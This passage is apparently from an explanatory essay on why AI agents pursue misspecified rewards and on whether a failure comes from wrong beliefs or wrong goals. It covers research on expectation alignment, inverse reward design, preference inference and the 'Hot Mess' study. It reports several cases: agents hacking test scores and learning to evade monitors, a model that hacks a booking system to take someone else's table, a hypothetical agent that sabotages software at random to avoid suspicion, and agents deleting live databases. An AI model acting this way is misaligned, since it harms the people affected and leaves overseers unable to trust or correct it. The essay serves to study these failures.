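When no separate measure is available, unusually high scores are a useful warning. METR inspected high-scoring runs by hand on one set of tasks and found several hacks, but it found many more when it read every run of the same tasks, because failed attempts at cheating don't raise the score. Checking for unusually high scores also can't work where a task is scored only as passed or failed. Pan and colleagues proposed comparing an agent's behavior with that of a trusted, moderately good policy, which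 might catch a car that stops on the ramp even though its score looks fine.

The separate measure must also stay out of training. METR warns that if developers penalize an agent when a monitor catches it cheating, they may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the score and then fixing the score.

A low true reward doesn't say whether the agent had a wrong goal or a wrong belief. Regret, combined with the agent's own predictions, can help to separate them. An agent's regret is the true reward it could have earned minus what it did earn:

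$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{true}}(\pi') - J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that research on goal misgeneralization already uses regret to measure performance. The robot that never changes its gloves has a regret of 8 − (−3) = 11. If it wrote down beforehand that it would dress 12 wounds and cause three infections, and it did, its action model was right and the fault is probably in its goal. The planner with the faulty domain file wrongly predicted clean gloves, which suggests that the fault is in its action model.

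For this to work, the agent has to predict the things that people care about. A robot with no concept of infection could correctly predict 12 dressed wounds and appear to understand its actions fully. The agent should also predict whether the hospital will approve of the result. A robot that expects the hospital to be pleased with 12 dressed wounds and three infections has misunderstood what it was asked to do, while one that expects a complaint and carries on has a different goal from the hospital's.

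## The designer is mistaken about what the agent's actions do

The robot that never changes its gloves earns one point for each wound it dresses, and a designer at the hospital chose that reward. She may have believed that fetching a tray leaves the gloves clean, the same error as in the faulty domain file. If so, she had no reason to mention gloves or infections, because she would have expected a robot that dresses more wounds to treat more patients. The robot has a correct action model but pursues the wrong goal, in this case because the designer's action model was false.

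Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan, computer scientists at Colorado State University, have done the most to develop this view. People can make the same kind of error when they leave a token available to an agent without knowing how much the token allows it to delete, as at PocketOS, or when they wrongly believe that a test environment is isolated from the internet.

### Expectations instead of a true reward

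Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a designer who starts with the outcomes she wants and looks for a reward that she thinks will produce them. Their framework has four parts:

- $\mathcal{D}^R$ is the agent's model of the task, including what each action does. The framework treats it as accurate.
- $\mathcal{D}^H$ is the human's model of the same task, which may give the agent different actions or different effects.
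- $\mathbb{E}^H$ is the set of outcomes the human expects. Each expectation limits how often the agent visits certain states. The frequency is zero for a state it must avoid and above zero for one it must reach.
- $\mathcal{P}^H$ is the human's idea of how the agent plans. It gives the policies she thinks the agent might choose under a given reward.

A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy she thinks the agent might choose would meet all her expectations in her own model. A human-sufficient reward $R$ is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal in the agent's model breaks at least one of them:

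$$\exists\, \pi \in \Pi^*(\mathcal{D}^R, R),\ \exists\, e \in \mathbb{E}^H: \ \pi \text{ breaks } e \text{ in } \mathcal{D}^R.$$

Here $\Pi^*(\mathcal{D}^R, R)$ is the set of policies that earn the most reward in the agent's model.

Suppose the hospital's designer expects the robot to dress the wound, but never with dirty gloves. In her model, the best policy is to fetch a tray and dress the wound, and the gloves stay clean throughout, so a reward of one point per wound is human-sufficient. In the robot's model, the same two steps end with a wound dressed in dirty gloves, so the reward is misspecified.

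To the designer, the reward she wrote is the true one, because it produces exactly what she wants in the world as she imagines it. This definition therefore doesn't compare the written reward with a separate true one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the agent should try to recover her expectations, which carry over from her model to the real task even when her reward doesn't.

### Two buttons

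Their main example is an agent that can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can do nothing afterward. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the buttons:

| Button | Where the supervisor thinks it leads | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| A | safe state | unsafe state |
| B | unsafe state | safe state |

In this framework, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent acts only once, so the supervisor chooses only two numbers, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$. She will accept a reward function only if $r(A) > r(B)$, because she thinks A is safe. The agent will reliably reach the safe state only if $r(B) > r(A)$. No reward function can meet both conditions, so writing it more carefully won't help her while she is mistaken about what the buttons do.

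The example works only because the reward is for pressing buttons. If the supervisor could reward the agent for ending up in the safe state, she would, and her confusion would be harmless because the agent knows where the buttons lead and would press B. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states in their own experiments. This example would not prove their theorem in that setting, though others might.

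So a designer's false beliefs about means do less damage if she rewards only ends. But rewarding only ends doesn't protect the hospital, whose reward is already for an outcome and fails because it leaves out another outcome. A penalty for dressing wounds with dirty gloves would work in both models, but the designer sees no need for it.

### Working backward from the reward

If the agent knows the designer's model, it can use her reward to work out what she may have expected. The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* assumes that she wants the agent to reach some states and avoid others, and that she correctly works out which policies are optimal in her own model:

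1. Find the policies that are optimal in the human's model under the written reward. If any of them visits a state, she can't have forbidden it, or she would have rejected the reward. If any of them misses a state, she can't require it. This leaves a list of states that she may forbid and a list that she may require.
2. In the agent's model, look for a policy that visits every state she may require and none that she may forbid. If there is one, use it.
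3. Otherwise, find where the best compromise falls short and ask her about a state there: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" A yes makes the requirement firm, and a no removes the state from the list. Then return to step 2.

Each search is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

The hospital robot's designer may forbid every state with dirty gloves, because the best policy in her model never involves them. But the robot can't fetch a tray without dirtying its gloves. It can resolve this with one question, by asking whether it must avoid holding a tray in dirty gloves. If she says no, it can fetch the tray, change its gloves and then dress the wound. It must still avoid dressing a wound with dirty gloves, although nobody has mentioned that state.

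Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with four grid sizes and five random layouts for each size. In one kind, the agent could use a moving walkway that the human didn't know about. In others, the human was wrong about obstacles, doors, puddles or paths. A program that knew the correct answers answered in place of the user.

They compared the algorithm with two others. One asks the user about possible side effects, and it failed to solve a single problem within 30 minutes. The other was a simplified version of inverse reward design, an older method that tries to infer the reward the designer had in mind. These are the average results on the largest grids:

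| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Seconds taken | Expectations broken by simplified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddles | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The new algorithm is designed never to break an expectation, and it queried the human about only a small fraction of the states. But the comparison favors it, because the simplified baseline skipped the inference step that defines inverse reward design. The baseline rewarded every state the human might require, penalized every state she might forbid, and made no queries. The results are therefore better evidence that querying the human helps than that inverse reward design fails.

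The guarantee also depends on the agent knowing the human's model, which the experiments gave it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a small error in a model of how people behave can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the reward inferred from their behavior. Under assumptions the paper calls reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

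### What users don't think to mention

Mechergui and Sreedharan had already applied the idea to classical planning in *Goal Alignment* (2024). A user asks a robot for tea and suggests a plan: fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good tea leaves from the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can run her plan in her model to see what result she expected. It then asks which parts of that result matter to her. Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't work, because she would never think to add that the tea should be made with water.

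The experiments simulated users with false beliefs by removing preconditions and delete effects from standard planning domains. The hospital's domain file had the same fault, but here the planner's file is correct and the user is wrong. Without asking anything, the robot found a plan that was sure to satisfy the user in 13 of 25 problems, but in the blocks-stacking domain it had to ask about nearly every fact.

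*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) studies goals that users don't state because they think the agent can't avoid achieving them. In the paper's example, a tourist who doesn't know that the city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum. She wants to see the river and the city center on the way, but doesn't say so because she thinks every route crosses the river and passes through the center. The agent sends her by metro, so she sees neither.

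Tulli and colleagues use the term "bottleneck" for a state that every route to the goal must pass through. Their agent doesn't know the user's exact model, but it has a set of possible ones. It collects the bottlenecks from all of them and looks for a policy that visits every one. If no such policy exists, it asks the user which bottlenecks she cares about, starting with any that it can't reach at all. If she cares about one of those, the task is impossible. Otherwise, the agent no longer has to visit it.

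They compared this method with asking about every bottleneck. On 4 × 4 grids, asking about every bottleneck took an average of 3.7 to 4.8 questions, while their method took 2.0 to 3.3. On 8 × 8 grids, their method asked 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, but just as many in the fourth, which had few bottlenecks. They ran each configuration only three times and haven't yet tested the method on people.

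Users of language-model agents also make requests based on false beliefs. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) found that about 47% of user instructions in a set of real coding sessions were incomplete or incorrect for the task. Agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of these cases. In one example, a program can't find a package, so the user asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program runs in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it doesn't help.

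Ruan and colleagues then built 390 test cases in which the user has a false belief. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work out what the user believed before proposing a solution, its average score rose by 13 points. Since the user is wrong in every case, the test can't measure how often an agent prompted this way would second-guess users who are right.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, et al., 2017) also treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In its example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that will drive over dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it. Her training environment had no lava, so a reward that did penalize it would have led to the same behavior there. The robot should therefore conclude that she might have meant either reward, and stay off the lava.

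They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behavior in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

- $\tilde{w}$ is the written reward and $w^*$ the true one, each a list of weights on features such as grass.
- $\tilde{M}$ is the environment that the designer had in mind.
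- $\xi$ is a path that the robot might take there under the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along it.
- $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of $w^*$ from $\tilde{w}$, then picks a path that does well even under the worst of them. In simulations with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing, this robot drove onto lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback of this caution, which is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

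The method assumes that the robot knows $\tilde{M}$ and that the designer predicts fairly well how it will behave there. Later work keeps this assumption. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), for example, the robot and the designer have the same training environments. Alice overlooked one terrain, but she is right about the terrains she considered. The supervisor with the two buttons, by contrast, is wrong about the environment she wrote her reward for.

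Mechergui and Sreedharan's claim that their theorem rules out inverse reward design in such cases seems too strong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\tilde{M}$ as the world where the designer *believes* the agent will act, so a robot that knew her false model could use it as $\tilde{M}$. When she rewards pressing A, the robot could then infer that she may be doing so because she wants the safe state and thinks A leads there. But she may simply want A pressed, so the robot would still need to ask her.

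### Flaws the designer knows about

The hospital may have known all along that its robot would skip changing gloves. It may have chosen to count dressed wounds because it could do so immediately, whereas infections take days to appear. In that case, the hospital's action model is correct, and trying to correct the hospital's beliefs would change nothing.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition doesn't cover this case. Under it, only a human-sufficient reward can be misspecified, and a reward that the designer expects to cause infections isn't human-sufficient if she wants to avoid them. Their account explains rewards that fail in ways the designer didn't expect, but it explains little about a flawed reward that she knowingly accepts.

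Designers often compromise knowingly. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers often replace the true measure of success with a more detailed reward because agents learn faster from it. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that what designers want is too complex to write down exactly. In its model, once the true reward is fixed, the written reward doesn't depend on the environment, so the model doesn't include designers' mistakes about particular actions.

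Designers can also understand every action and still be surprised by what the agent does. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world where an agent must drink before it can eat, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. The best policy for 53% of the experts' rewards didn't do the task. Many experts treated the reward as a grade for each situation and action, but learning algorithms add rewards up over time. Some rewards in this world make it best to stand at the water and keep drinking. *Expectation Alignment* can represent this error in $\mathcal{P}^H$, the human's idea of how the agent plans, but explaining what eating and drinking do wouldn't fix it.

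Many developers now train a reward from human feedback instead of writing one, but the person giving feedback may be mistaken about what the AI did. Anca Dragan gave an example in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees the booking and approves, unaware of how the model got it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the person believes the AI did.

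Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that people cared about the cards. Current models know this, and Dragan now worries that developers can't reliably turn that knowledge into what the model is trained to pursue.

### Asking people to predict the agent

Researchers can test whether a designer has a false model of an agent by asking her to predict its actions and comparing her predictions with what it does. In *RACCER* (2023), participants saw explanations of an agent's behavior in ten states, then predicted its action in ten more. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes a similar test, in which people studied a summary of an agent's policy and predicted its actions in states the summary left out.

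The test has to cover predictions of what the agent's actions will do, as well as which actions it will take. The supervisor who mixed up the buttons would correctly predict that the agent will press A, because she rewarded it for that, but she would be wrong about what happens after it presses A.

The designer should also be asked whether she would be happy with the result. If the hospital's designer predicts that the robot will use clean gloves and it dresses wounds with dirty ones, her action model is probably wrong, although she may instead have misjudged how the robot would respond to the reward. If she predicts the infections and dislikes them, she knew about the flaw. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani, 2024) offers a way to measure that dislike by comparing how a person ranks a set of behaviors with how the reward ranks them. This comparison can reveal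 a bad reward, but without her predictions it can't show whether she was surprised.

People also tend to underestimate learning agents. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analyzed 816 statements by people who had watched reinforcement learning agents, and found that observers often mistook exploration for aimlessness and assumed a weaker learning process than the agents had. A designer who underestimates an agent is unlikely to guard against the shortcuts it might find. Showing people the agent's rewards may help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), only eight participants pointed out a subtle bug in an agent's behavior, and all eight had seen its rewards.

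## Can behavior alone show whether a belief or a goal was wrong?

A hospital can ask a designer what she expected her robot to do, but most robots can't give reasons for their actions, and a language model may make up its reasons afterward. Investigators may therefore have only a record of what the agent did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without further assumptions, no amount of this evidence is enough to show whether the fault lay in what the agent believed or in what it wanted.

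### Every policy fits every goal

Armstrong and Mindermann studied inverse reinforcement learning, a way of working out what people want by watching what they do, but their argument applies to any agent. They split an agent into a reward $R$, which is what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner covers everything that connects wants to actions, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

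For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$ is enough to prove this. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Suppose $\pi$ is the policy of the robot that never changes its gloves. These three splits all produce it:

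| Planner | Reward | The robot, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything it does, and always picks what it dislikes |

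Every sensible split also has a mirror image. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A robot that has the goal of dressing wounds and is good at it behaves exactly like a robot that has the goal of leaving them undressed but always chooses the actions that minimize its own reward.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Every split must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The splits in the table add only a few lines to the policy, so they are about as short as possible. Reversing two signs also takes little code, so the right split and its mirror image are about equally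 simple. The right split is probably longer than the three in the table because it has to record which biases the agent has and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and program length depends on the programming language.

People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

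### Two robots with dirty gloves

An investigator would dismiss the explanation that a robot dislikes everything it does, but it's harder to choose between two plausible explanations. For example, a misinformed robot might want to dress wounds without infecting anyone, but wrongly believe that fetching a tray leaves its gloves clean. An uncaring robot might know that its gloves are dirty, but care only about the number of wounds it dresses.

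A dressed wound is worth 1, and changing gloves takes time worth half a wound. The risk and cost of infection are the same as before, so the misinformed robot would subtract ¼ × 5 = 1.25 if it knew its gloves were dirty. These are the values that each robot gives to its two actions:

| Situation | Action | Misinformed robot | Uncaring robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has fetched a tray | Dress the wound at once | **1** | **1** |
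| | Change gloves first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It has emptied a bin | Dress the wound at once | −0.25 | **1** |
| | Change gloves first | **0.5** | 0.5 |

If the hospital has watched the robots only while they fetch trays, it has seen both of them dress every wound immediately. Hesitation wouldn't help the hospital tell them apart, because both robots see the same difference in value between their options. Watching them dress more wounds while fetching trays wouldn't help either.

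One choice after emptying a bin is enough to tell the two robots apart. Both know that bins dirty gloves, so the misinformed robot changes its gloves and the uncaring one doesn't. The test works because the robots' beliefs agree in this situation but their goals still differ.

But the hospital has to know that the robots have the same beliefs about bins. A robot that wants to prevent infections but is wrong about both trays and bins would dress the wound at once in either case, just as a robot that doesn't care about infections would. Each further test can rule out some combinations of belief and goal, but others will still fit all the behavior observed so far.

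Assuming that the agent is rational doesn't help either if its beliefs can be anything. Take any policy, and any goal that ranks some states above others. An agent with that goal will follow the policy if it believes that each action in the policy leads to its favorite state and that every other action leads to its least favorite. A false action model can therefore make any such goal fit any policy, as an arbitrary planner does in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Real agents usually see some results of their actions, which limits how wrong their beliefs can remain. For example, a robot that can see its dirty gloves shouldn't keep believing for long that they are clean.

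### Finding the belief when the goal is known

An observer who knows what an agent wants can work out what it believes. If we know that the supervisor with the two buttons wants the safe state, and she presses A, she probably thinks A leads there. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use this idea to infer a user's mistaken action model from her attempts at tasks with known rewards. They then use that model to infer what she wants in new tasks.

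The method assumes that the user acts almost optimally given her beliefs, that those beliefs don't change, and that the observer knows how the system really works. It searches for the action model that makes her recorded actions most likely. One task isn't enough, because a model in which every action leads straight to the target would explain anything she did. With several targets, the same action model has to explain her attempts at all of them.

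Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users in a 7 × 7 grid, where any square could be the target. These users had mixed up the controls, so that the "left" button might move them down. The method recovered their beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew. It also did better when the user had the same confusion everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square. In another simulation, the method correctly recovered a user's belief that objects have no inertia.

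The researchers then tried to infer the users' rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed because it assumed that the users understood the controls. It succeeded once it was given the action model that the researchers' method had learned. Estimating the reward and the action model together did better than chance but much worse than learning the action model first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

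Twelve people also played *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and by the method's estimate, their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. A program then inferred where each player expected an action to take the craft and substituted one that would take it there. Players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their rating of whether the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

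This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it, since nobody could check their beliefs directly. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much thought.

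### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Often the observer doesn't know the goal either. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer both at once with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes what an agent wants, what it believes, how noisily it chooses, and how much it gives in to temptation. $P(\theta)$ is how plausible such an agent is before anyone observes its behavior. Agents are assumed to choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula, and all parameter values within set ranges are assumed to be equally likely beforehand.

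In one example, someone walks the long way round to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or she may have known and taken the long route to avoid walking past a donut store that would tempt her. The program gives a probability to each account instead of choosing one. If she probably thought the shop was open, the program infers that she probably likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route isn't evidence of whether she likes them.

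In another example, the agent eats at the donut store twice and the café once. The program gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, because its route there suggests it was trying to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The program and the people agree, but both figures are close to 50%. The agreement also shows only that the program's assumptions match people's, since the agent was a drawing on a grid and had no real preference to compare with the answers.

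The false beliefs in this study were about which restaurants were open, so they were state errors. An observer could add false action models to $\theta$ in the same way, but would still have to decide in advance how likely each one is. $P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)$ is the same for the two robots, so watching them fetch trays would not change the hospital's judgment.

Some methods avoid the question of whether a belief or a goal was wrong by assuming that the agent has no false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a formula for inferring an agent's goal and beliefs together, then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, so only the goal and the state of the world are left to infer.

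In goal recognition, a related problem in classical planning, an observer watches part of a plan and picks the agent's goal from a list. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) extends this to observers who are unsure what the actions do. As in Nguyen and colleagues' work on robust plans, the observer can mark a precondition or effect as possible rather than certain. The method uses landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. If the hospital robot has fetched a tray, it has reached a landmark for dressing a wound but not for mopping the floor.

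*Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) reports fast and accurate goal recognition on thousands of problems in 15 domains, including when the observer missed some of the agent's actions. Pereira made these problems by removing information from complete domain models, so the observer's knowledge had gaps but the agent's did not. The results show that an observer can often recognize a goal without fully understanding the actions, but they don't show that it could do so when the agent misunderstands them.

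### When the observer is slightly wrong about the agent

All these methods rely on a model of how the agent acts on its goals, and no such model is exactly right. A small mistake in the model can make a method miss something the agent cares about a great deal.

Suppose a robot can fetch a tray or wait for a nurse to bring one, and waiting is worth 10. It gains 1,000 if it returns with clean gloves and loses 1,000 if they are dirty. The gloves stay clean on 51% of trips, and the robot knows this, so fetching is worth

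$$0.51 \times 1000 - 0.49 \times 1000 = 20,$$

and it fetches the tray. An observer who assumes that the robot expects clean gloves on 50% of trips would calculate that fetching is worth 0 to such a robot. She would reject the true reward, because a robot with that reward should have waited. She might conclude instead that the robot likes trays and doesn't care about its gloves. She was wrong about its action model by a single percentage point.

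Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that if an observer is even slightly wrong about what the agent thinks its actions do, no standard method can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, which they call very large. The same is true of an error about how much the agent discounts future rewards. An error about how randomly the agent chooses does no harm under the usual models, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

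These are worst cases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* had reached a milder conclusion under certain conditions. Skalse and Abate object that the paper leaves one of those conditions largely unexamined, and that two rewards can be close under its distance measure even when they rank policies in opposite orders. They also suggest avoiding their own result by considering only a limited set of rewards. An observer who assumed that the robot's stakes never exceed 100 could rule out the reward in the example, but that assumption would also have to be correct.

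Agents that are still learning are even harder to interpret, because their beliefs change while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can recover such an agent's reward under some assumptions about how the agent improves, but that no method can guarantee this in other cases.

### Perhaps there is no stable goal to find

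So far, the question has been which belief and which goal explain the behavior. A language model may have no stable belief or goal behind a given failure. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that AI systems may fail because they are a "hot mess", meaning that they act in ways that serve no consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

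$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

The arithmetic is simple for a coding task with one test that the agent passes with probability $q$. The error is $1-q$, the squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. Dividing the variance by the error leaves $q$:

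| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.98 |

So on coding tasks, high error-incoherence means that most failures are on tests the agent often passes. This doesn't hold exactly for multiple-choice questions, for which Hägele and colleagues measure error differently.

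They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, 500 coding tasks, and questions about safety, with at least 30 attempts at each. All of these models are now more than a year old. The main findings were:

- **Longer reasoning went with less consistent errors.** This held for every model and kind of task. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate.
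- **Size had mixed effects.** Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors became less consistent, though this trend was noisy.
- **Averaging helped.** The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, so averaging 32 answers cut it to about a thirty-second, while the bias stayed the same.

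Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this as models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

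Bias doesn't distinguish wrong beliefs from wrong goals, though. The misinformed robot and the uncaring robot both dress every wound with dirty gloves, so both have an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with systematic misalignment, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief.

High variance also doesn't show that a goal is missing. Suppose an agent deliberately sabotages a company's software in one run out of 50, chosen at random to avoid suspicion. It passes 98% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.98, the same as for an agent that slips once in 50 runs by accident. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the "Hot Mess" paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning, and that its experiments don't justify its conclusions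 about future alignment problems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* adds that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models.

Hägele and colleagues accept part of this, writing that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about hidden objectives. They also believe that their tasks had no serious reward misspecification. They expect the bias from a badly written reward to dominate as models improve, so they recommend more work on reward hacking.

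Their results still matter for investigating incidents. In almost every attempt, Sonnet 4 changed its answer to one question about being disconnected, although the researchers picked that question because its answers varied so much. If an agent deletes a database once but wouldn't do it again in 30 identical runs, its log may not reflect any settled belief or goal.

### What an observer needs besides behavior

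Rerunning the agent can show whether its behavior is stable, but not whether a wrong belief or a wrong goal caused it. To tell which, the observer needs evidence about the agent's beliefs that doesn't depend on assumptions about its goals, or vice versa. Reddy and colleagues knew the goals because they set the tasks themselves. The agent's written prediction of what its action will do, made before it acts, can also provide this evidence if the agent reports its beliefs honestly.

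Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat hers, and he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he does have them. Her goals in these two cases are opposites, but different beliefs lead her to the same call. Looking inside the agent is another option for telling such cases apart.

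If Alice were a program, we could read her code to tell whether her belief or her goal was wrong. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below one half. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a language model's internal activations have no names.

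Someone could also change what Alice believes and watch what she does. Once she learns that Bob doesn't have the tens, she will still call if she wants his money, but fold if she wants him to win. This test works only if the news changes her belief about Bob's cards but not her goal.

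## Correcting the belief and watching whether the behavior stops

Telling Alice that Bob doesn't have the tens is an intervention test. Investigators change one thing that an agent reads or sees, rerun the agent, and check whether its action changes. They can repeat this hundreds of times with a language model. When a model stops misbehaving after someone clears up a misunderstanding, some researchers conclude that it was only mistaken. Others argue that a model with a wrong goal may also stop once its instructions are clear enough.

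### The point at which an agent stops

Take again an agent that may be about to reset the live database instead of staging, but suppose that it can't check. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the reset being harmful, $B$ its gain if the reset is harmless and $C$ the cost it counts if not. It goes ahead as long as $(1-p)B$ exceeds $pC$, which means

$$p < \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

If it goes ahead at $p = 5\%$, then $C$ must be less than 19 times $B$. That alone isn't damning, because $C$ could still be 18 times $B$. Investigators learn more by raising $p$ until the agent stops. If it stops at $p^*$, then $C/B = (1-p^*)/p^*$:

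| Agent stops when $p$ reaches | Cost of harm, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

A company that would give up 999 resets to avoid losing its live data once wants its agent to stop when the chance of that loss reaches 0.1%. An agent that stops only at 20% has a goal error, because it counts the loss as only four times the gain. An agent that doesn't care whose data it deletes gains $B$ either way, so its $C$ is $-B$. Going ahead is then worth $B$ whatever $p$ is, so no warning will stop it.

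Most experimenters tell the agent outright that its action is harmful or unwanted, instead of raising $p$ gradually. This should push $p$ close to 1. Every agent with a positive $C$ then stops, including one that would have taken an 85% risk of destroying the data. So an agent that stops after a blunt correction gives the harm some weight, but possibly too little.

Investigators also control only what they tell the agent about the risk, while $p$ is the risk the agent believes there is. If they tell it the risk is 50% but it believes the risk is 10%, and it stops, they will conclude that $C$ equals $B$ when $C$ is nine times $B$.

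### Model forensics

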